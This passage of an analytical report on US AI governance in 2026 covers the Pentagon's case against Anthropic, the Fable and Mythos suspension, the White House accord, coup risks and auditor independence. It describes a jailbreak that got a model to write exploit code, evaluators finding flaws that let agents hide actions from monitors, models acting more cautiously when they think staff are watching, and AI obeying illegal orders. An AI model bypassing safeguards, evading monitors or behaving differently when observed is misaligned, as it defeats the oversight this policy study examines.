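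Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

Hegseth's two threats implied different views of how replaceable Claude was. Excluding Anthropic would do the military little harm if other models could do the same work, but forcing it to supply Claude made sense only if they couldn't. Claude was probably partly replaceable. The Treasury removed it within about a week, but the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to do so. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to a press report that Lin cites, and one Anthropic partner moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

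The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing its own Pentagon sales did. The company estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", compared with the $200 million agreement. Unlike an ordinary customer changing supplier, the government was also trying to take away other customers' business.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that one of the statutes allowed the department to exclude Anthropic only if there was a risk of deliberate sabotage. That statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do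 unrelated business with Anthropic, although the department could still choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled differently under the second statute. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she believed this law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

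The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work. The September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that the designation at issue there left contractors free to use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

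On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

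The Pentagon could give up Claude more easily because it had other suppliers. Those suppliers would also have helped a regulator that wanted to suspend Anthropic for breaking a safety rule. In this case, however, the government used the availability of rivals to punish Anthropic for refusing to remove limits that the company considered necessary for safety. More developers give officials more power over each one, whether they want it to add a safeguard or remove one. Only laws and courts can restrict how officials use that power, and the two courts disagreed about how much the law allowed.

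Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Pentagon can reply that an army shouldn't have to rely on software that may refuse a lawful order. That is a good reason to exclude Claude from weapons systems, but not to stop a contractor from using it for unrelated commercial work.

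Being the only supplier might not have protected Anthropic either. Excluding it would have left the Pentagon with no supplier, but Hegseth could still have tried to force it to supply Claude. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position if several developers had insisted on the same limits. Because only a few companies could supply the Pentagon, they might have found it easy to agree on limits, but each would have had a reason to break the agreement and take the contract.

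A developer can also quickly become harder to replace. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to deploy the model. Lin had blocked the California measures by then, but her order didn't require any agency to use Mythos. Officials presumably wanted it because it could do something better than other available models could. Lin treated their interest as evidence that they didn't really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

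### Fines, limits on one model and halted training

A government can usually fine a developer, restrict one of its models or halt a training run instead of suspending the whole company, and most users will keep their service. Threats to impose these partial sanctions are more credible because carrying them out would harm the government less. But the sanctions also have to hurt the developer enough to change its behaviour, and some do nothing to reduce the danger itself.

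A fine doesn't interrupt service unless it threatens the company's survival, but it may be too small to deter anyone. HSBC's payment was roughly five weeks of its 2012 pre-tax profit. KPMG's $456 million included $128 million for the fees it had earned from the shelters. A firm that expected to pay the same total if caught would still expect to profit from such a scheme unless it thought the chance of being caught was above 28 per cent. This calculation leaves out the damage to KPMG's reputation and the two tax practices it had to close, so the real deterrent was stronger.

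The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover equals about eleven days of a large developer's revenue. Suppose that obeying a safety rule would delay a model for four months and reduce revenue by a tenth over those months. The delay would cost about 3.3 per cent of annual revenue, which is more than the fine, so a developer that cared only about money would do better to break the rule. But the EU can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal, which could remove most of the gain from breaking the rule.

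Users lose much less when a government restricts one model than when it suspends the whole company, because the company's other models can partly replace the restricted one. Suppose a developer has half the market, and its newest model accounts for a fifth of its sales, or 10 per cent of the market. If rivals and the developer's older models can replace 80 per cent of that model's value, users lose 2 per cent of v when it is withdrawn, compared with 35 per cent when the company is suspended in the earlier example.

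Boeing is good evidence that regulators can impose such restrictions even when a company has only one large rival. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months from March 2019, while airlines continued to fly Boeing's other aircraft. After the panel blew off in 2024, the agency capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. The government found it easier to stop Boeing's best-selling aircraft than to convict the company. But the agency didn't ground the MAX until after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

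An order restricting one model works less well if the company's other models share the same flaw, and it does little to limit internal use unless it covers that too. KPMG could close its tax practices and continue auditing because the two businesses were separate, but an AI developer may use the same model in its coding tools, its customer service products and its own research. If that model is dangerous, even a limited order may have to cover much of what the company sells.

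Halting a training run avoids this problem at first, because nobody yet depends on the unfinished model. When Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model in November 2026, customers could keep using its existing ones. A halt can still be expensive for the developer. At the rough figures used earlier, a run on 130,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour costs about $280 million a month. The developer could recover part of that by using the chips to serve customers, but it would lose time against its rivals.

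The government may also want the unfinished model, perhaps for military use or to stay ahead of China, and could then find a long halt almost as hard to accept as a suspension. A halt also doesn't address a dangerous model already in use. Inspectors would need to check that the developer hadn't moved the work to another data centre under a different name.

Officials don't always choose the narrowest sanction available. Under the law in the California case, Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available before excluding Anthropic. He said they weren't, but Lin found no discussion of any such measure in the department's records. The department could, for example, have relied on the tests it already ran before using each new version of Claude, or chosen another supplier. A law that lists partial sanctions may therefore need to make officials explain why a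 milder one wouldn't work, and let a court check the explanation.

Partial sanctions also need a stronger measure to follow if the company ignores them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators can rely mostly on mild measures if firms know that harsher ones will follow. Boeing broke its first agreement and eventually received another that let it avoid a conviction. If an AI developer ignored an order to stop training, a court could order its cloud provider to disconnect the chips used for that run. This would stop the training without interrupting service to customers if the developer served them from other chips.

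## What happens to oversight when developers and the government share interests

A court can order a cloud provider to disconnect a developer's chips only if somebody in government asks it to. Officials may choose not to ask because they are waiting for the developer's next model, hold shares in the company, or need it to stay ahead of China. This differs from capture because the officials are pursuing their own aims, which they may sincerely believe are the public's, and the developer shares those aims. Both can prefer to keep a test result secret or release a model quickly without either corrupting the other.

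Laffont and Tirole's model of an agency that hides what it knows can show the difference. There, Congress could secure a report with a reward of R/k, the most that the developer could make silence worth to officials. Now suppose that the officials would themselves lose G by reporting, perhaps because their own department relies on the model. The reward then has to satisfy

s ≥ R/k + G

In the earlier example, R/k was $250 million. Strict rules on gifts to officials and on their later jobs might raise k, the cost to the developer of a one-dollar favour, from 2 to 50. That would cut R/k to $10 million but leave G unchanged, so an agency with no corrupt officials could still keep a developer's secrets.

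### Only one president

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect developers of advanced AI to work closely with the US government however many developers there are. But they predict closer ties with each project when there are fewer projects, because government attention is limited ("there's only one President"). Each project would then also get more of the government's other resources, and it and the government would become less independent of each other.

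If the president and senior officials could spare 240 hours a year for the heads of frontier developers, an even split would give each head 20 hours with twelve developers and 60 with four. An inspectorate's time divides in the same way. So if having fewer developers helps inspectors know each company better, it should also help presidents know each chief executive better.

The weak point is the assumption that officials divide their time equally. A president can spend all 240 hours on one favourite developer out of twelve, and a trade association can represent all twelve at a single meeting. A government can still be close to one developer in a large field, though it is harder to be close to all of them.

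### Customer, investor and competitor

The US government is becoming a more committed customer of AI developers. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 requires officials to issue binding directives that expand the use of AI tools for cyber defence. It also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models before release, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Three days later, the administration issued a memorandum to help national-security agencies adopt AI faster. Agencies are therefore under a stronger obligation to use frontier AI than developers are to have it checked.

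A customer can test a product rigorously, but mainly for defects that affect the customer. The National Security Agency might check carefully whether a model leaks secrets, yet have little reason to publicise the model's ability to break into foreign networks, because the agency may want to use that ability. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), a leaked draft of the order would have had the agency conduct classified evaluations of frontier models. By then, according to news reports, the agency had already begun to deploy one of these models.

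If the government owned part of a company, it would lose money when it restrained that company. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that by early 2026 the government had taken direct stakes in 12 private firms and had usually become the largest shareholder. *National Security and the New Command Economy* (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026) mentions Intel, U.S. Steel and producers of critical minerals, none of which is a frontier developer. Investors valued Anthropic, a frontier developer, at $965 billion in May 2026. If the government owned 10 per cent of Anthropic and a safety order reduced the company's value by 5 per cent, the government would lose about $4.8 billion on paper. A "golden share" like the one in U.S. Steel, which gives the state control over certain corporate decisions, would create less of a conflict if it carried no right to profits.

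The government already has a conflict of interest over AI chips. It lifted security restrictions on some sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, so an official who refuses a licence also turns down money for the government. The Republican chair of the House committee on China and its senior Democrat both objected, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). The administration replied that the security risk was minimal because Nvidia had already sold the chip widely in China.

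A government that guaranteed a developer's debts would have a similar reason to keep it in business. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal backstop for data-centre loans and then withdrew it. David Sacks responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and if one failed, others would replace it. That argument would be harder to make if the country had only one such company.

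Competition with China gives officials another reason to protect developers. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony that day. The draft would have given the government access to some models for 90 days before launch and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Görgen, citing the Washington Post, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening. The version Trump signed in June cut the access period to 30 days.

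Two of the three callers ran frontier developers, so the cancellation could be a case of regulatory capture. But a president who already believed that delay would help China might have cancelled even if no one had called. Limits on lobbying would have stopped the calls without changing that belief.

The belief that domestic regulation holds America back against China is open to dispute, and an essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, treats it as a fallacy. Even a government that accepts it needs only one of its developers to win. If the country has four strong developers, the government could hold back a careless one and still expect to lead, whereas holding back its only developer would slow the whole national effort. The number of developers seems to matter more for this route to shared interests than for the other two.

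### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The government and Anthropic began June 2026 in open conflict and ended it with closer ties. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, reported that the finding made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos.

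The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and finds the facts unclear.

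The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over jailbreaks this narrow, nearly all new releases would stop.

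Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. If so, suspending Fable did very little to keep that code from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government may have had intelligence it couldn't share.

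On 26 June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. They lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, although the filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

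Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, and provide computing power for government research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an "uneasy truce". He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its models at will.

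Settling therefore gave Anthropic its models back and gave the government more access than its own voluntary order could guarantee. Neither had much reason to prolong the dispute to establish whether the jailbreak had been dangerous. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the public could fairly ask why the government suspended the models, but the public took no part in the negotiations.

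### Presidential regulation and the case for speed

*Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025) was written before the suspension and criticizes presidential regulation as a general way of governing. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply that criticism to the June episode, which fits all three complaints. The process was not transparent, because Commerce did not publish its order or its reasons at the time. Accountability was weak, because private talks ended the dispute before any court ruled. Policy was also unstable, as the dates show.

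| Date in 2026 | Federal action |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an order for voluntary reviews before release |
| 2 June | He signs a shorter version that rules out compulsory licensing |
| 12 June | Commerce uses export controls against two released models |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 August | Deadline for agencies to build the voluntary review framework |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished |

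The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server is receiving an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to such remote access. The rules also make an exception for widely distributed software, which might have covered Fable, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

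The best defence of the letter is that ordinary rulemaking, with public notice and comment, can take months, while attackers can use a jailbreak the day they learn of it. Suppose that a suspension costs users C per day, that there is a probability p that the danger is real, and that a real danger would do D of extra harm per day. Suspending the model is worthwhile if

pD > C

If C is $20 million a day and D is $1 billion (both figures are invented), a 2 per cent chance of real danger is enough to justify suspending the model. An official with one alarming report and no time to check it could reasonably suspend the model that evening.

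The same calculation weakens the case for continuing the suspension. D counts only the harm that Fable would add, so if attackers could get the same help from eight other models, D would be close to zero however well the jailbreak worked. Officials could test that within days. Urgency may justify acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why no hearing followed. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. By comparison, a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it.

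The suspension also led the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) to question how voluntary the pre-release reviews are. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release and cooperated on the risks, but the government still imposed export controls. Developers can now expect trouble if they decline a review, even though accepting one does not guarantee protection.

Some observers thought the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why officials had targeted only Anthropic's models. But the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, which suggests a wider concern. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that by late June, executives who had backed Trump in the hope of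 deregulation were calling the improvised system worse than anything Biden had proposed.

The public has yet to see any formal rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's unpublished framework as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it. A developer that has seen a secret rule can comply with it, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer has complied or the government has made an exception.

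### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign.

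The accord is one page long. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that the models don't break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator both check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

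These duties would improve detection if the companies carried them out, but they do much less for the other parts of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, although they will meet regularly to develop standards. Nobody has to stop a training run because of what an auditor finds, and the board committee is part of the company it oversees.

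The accord isn't legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The arrangement suited both sides, since the president could announce a safety agreement without slowing anyone down, and the companies could make promises that no agency would enforce. Some of the signatories may still have wanted binding rules, as Amodei has said he does.

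Consumer law might give the promises some force. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how, in the 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission began using its powers over unfair and deceptive practices to fill gaps in internet law. A company that told customers it was following the accord while ignoring it might be deceiving them. But the president appoints the commissioners, and a case against a signatory would also embarrass the president.

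Little followed in the next two months. The signatories had left open whether to turn the measures into law later. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members. At the end of November, VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws and no real enforcement.

### If a leader controls the systems

In the examples so far, shared interests lead to weak enforcement. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups raises the more serious possibility that a few leaders of a company or government could use advanced AI to seize power. By the reasoning in the earlier Forethought note, this would be easier with a single project, because no rival could match its systems or expose a hidden loyalty in them.

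Governments normally depend on large numbers of people who can refuse an illegal order. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and can face prosecution if they break it. An AI system that did their work might follow every instruction, including illegal ones, and the threat of prosecution might not deter it.

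Suppose an illegal order needs twenty officials to cooperate, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If copies of one model replace all twenty, and the model also has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the order goes through 90 per cent of the time, because all the copies make the same decision. Dividing the work among models from four developers lowers that to 66 per cent, and dividing it among models from twelve lowers it to 28 per cent.

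This makes a larger field look much safer, but only if the government divides the work and the models refuse independently. A leader planning a coup could test all twelve models in private and give every task to the most obedient one. Having several developers helps only if someone other than the leader has a say in which systems the government uses and what they will refuse to do. No coup of this kind has happened, and the probabilities are invented. Still, the argument affects who should test the models, because an agency that reports to the president is badly placed to look for a model's hidden loyalty to the president.

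### What close ties make possible

Closeness between developers and the government also benefits oversight. Unlike auditors without security clearances, government experts can compare a model's answers with classified facts about weapons and learn from an intelligence agency that a foreign service is trying to steal the model. They can also help the developer defend itself.

Regulators also get more access when developers trust them. Anthropic says that when the June dispute began, it had been working with government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years. In the weeks before Fable's launch, government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. A hostile regulator might have received only the documents it knew to request.

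But everything officials learn this way stays inside the executive branch unless a law requires them to pass it on. One solution would be to let security agencies test and protect the models, while a separate body with its own security-cleared staff and no stake in the next model receives the results and reports to Congress. The government would still keep the benefits of close ties with developers.

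### Who can check the executive

Courts are a strong check when the government and a developer are in conflict. A judge blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, which would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the digital-rights group EFF. But courts can act only if someone sues. If officials ignore a failed safety test and the developer welcomes this, neither will sue, and an ordinary citizen would struggle to show that they were personally harmed, as American courts require. A rival that lost business to the favoured company might have a better claim, which is one advantage of having several developers.

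Congress can summon officials, subpoena documents and withhold money without waiting for a plaintiff. Even so, senators aren't always kept informed. The investors who bought TikTok's American business agreed to pay the government $10 billion, and an article in Lawfare reports that senators, including Mark Warner, still lacked full information months after the announcement. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the June order and the unpublished framework, though the administration may resist on national-security grounds.

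States have less at stake than the federal government in federal contracts and the race with China. California receives reports of serious safety incidents directly from developers, so a federal agency can't keep all of them to itself. But California collects a lot of tax from these companies, and it can't inspect classified work.

Foreign regulators are independent of the president but depend on him for some of their access to models. The UK AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The June order, read literally, would later have barred the institute's British staff from using the model. Conner says the new framework might stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The EU is in a stronger position because it can restrict sales in its own market, though it may hesitate to provoke Washington.

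Oversight also depends on the people who do the work and the reporters they talk to. Much of what outsiders know about these events came from leaks, including the text of the May draft, the calls before Trump withdrew it and the first payment in the TikTok deal. Closer ties between developers and the government could make such leaks rarer, because more of the work could be classified and an engineer who leaks classified information risks prison, not just losing a job. Reporters can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, as one official privately urged them to do over TikTok. But agencies may withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets, and a frontier model's test results could be both.

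## Whether auditors can stay independent of a few large clients

An auditor from outside government could publish some information that officials and developers would rather keep private. But to find it, the auditor has to work closely with the developer, which decides who can work in its offices, use its systems and get answers to awkward questions. An auditor of frontier models has perhaps five possible clients, so losing one over an unfavorable report could mean losing a fifth of its income or of the systems it can study, a much larger share than an auditor with hundreds of clients would lose.

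Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) treats an auditor's other clients as a kind of deposit, which it forfeits if somebody catches it covering up for one of them. Suppose that a client provides a share s of the auditor's future income and will drop the auditor with probability q after an honest but damaging report. If the auditor hides the problem, a second inspector discovers this with probability r, and the auditor loses its licence and every client. Honesty then pays if

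r > qs

If q is 60 per cent, an auditor with sixty equal clients has reason to be honest as long as the chance of discovery is above 1 per cent. With five clients the chance has to be above 12 per cent, and with three, above 20 per cent.

However, having many clients doesn't reliably keep an auditor independent. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by this formula Andersen should have been strict. But the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than the firm did. A six-person team that works full time inside one AI developer is in a similar position, however many developers its employer serves.

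Taking no money from developers makes an auditor only partly independent of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, accepts no payment for assessing risks. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 such assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with a company. Of those 19, 18 covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three assessments, done without a company's involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, which are open-weight Chinese models. A developer that stopped cooperating could therefore hurt METR almost as much as a client that stopped paying would hurt a commercial auditor.

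### Who would choose, pay and act

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September essay would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside compulsory testing and auditing.

Under Anthropic's June framework, each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, to stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

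The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed review of the very largest developers' safety frameworks and an annual audit of whether large developers follow the frameworks they publish. The Commerce Department would license the reviewers and set conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would examine the market for assessors every year, as Amuse on X explains.

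Hassabis's proposal would follow FINRA's model, which sends its own examiners into broker-dealers and charges its members fees. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state attorney general to designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, as in Dean Ball's plan.

| Proposal | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | Whom it tells | Who can act on a finding |
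|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic provides offices and equipment | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams see | The public, after limited redactions | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, subject to an assignment system | Unsettled, since the evaluator may have no financial ties to the developer | Test results, risk reports and models | The public | A government agency, which could block a model |
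| FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | Governance, monitoring and safeguards | The developer, under Commerce's supervision | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| A body that copied FINRA | The body, which would use its own examiners | All members, through fees | Records that it demands from members | Its own enforcement staff | The body, by fine, suspension or expulsion |
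| California's SB 813, in its 2025 form | The developer, from designated bodies | The developer | Whatever the body requires for certification | The attorney general and legislature, in annual reports | The body, by withdrawing certification |

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to hire their own auditors, so the company under audit will choose its auditor and normally pay for the audit. Unless the law guarantees more, their contract will determine what the auditor may see and publish, and any penalty will have to come from the state. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would instead have regulated the auditors by setting up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Those measures could expose dishonest auditors but would not give auditors any new power over developers.

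Several of the proposals do more to produce findings than to make anyone act on them. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that broke such an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company in the top tier, although the bill also provides for criminal liability. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits aren't enough. An agency that reviewed models itself wouldn't depend on developers for business, but it could still defer to them.

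### What embedded evaluators have done

Outsiders had already worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI before Amodei made his proposal. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring.

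The external evaluators also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find what a company's own staff have missed. They are weaker evidence about whether outsiders would publish something the company badly wanted to hide.

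On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR staff what it called employee-level access. A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. The most detailed was with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July and August 2026 | From October 2026 | Agreed in November 2026 |
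| Size and length | Two researchers for three weeks | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Evidence on agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names |
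| Publication | A summary that OpenAI could redact, without disclosing the redactions | No veto; METR may describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms are clearly more generous, but it doesn't offer them to every evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators and that METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Since Anthropic decides who moves up, an evaluator that wants a higher tier has a reason not to displease it.

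A separate METR investigation, which Anthropic had invited before it committed to embedded evaluators, showed the value of close access most clearly. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up at all. METR's data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to believe.

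But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's report is only a mild test of its independence, because news that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast may alarm regulators but please the investors about to be offered Anthropic's shares. A report that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy would be a harder test.

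OpenAI's pilots are narrower than Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It had proposed a broader survey that would have covered internal incidents. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

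Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. This protects readers from rumour. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which could itself be revealing. But Apollo can't verify much independently if OpenAI controls the other evidence. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that in the week he left, auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman's pledge should already have settled.

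OpenAI does have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and published findings can become evidence in court. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers have more to lose by voluntarily letting evaluators in when states readily act on the findings, so access required by law would be more secure.

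Some auditors think embedding itself is a mistake. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warns that auditors who have a badge, a desk and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The same article describes a Transluce study in which models gave slightly more cautious answers, on average, when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. An embedded evaluator who tests a model through a staff account might therefore see more cautious behaviour than ordinary users do.

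### Pollution audits in Gujarat

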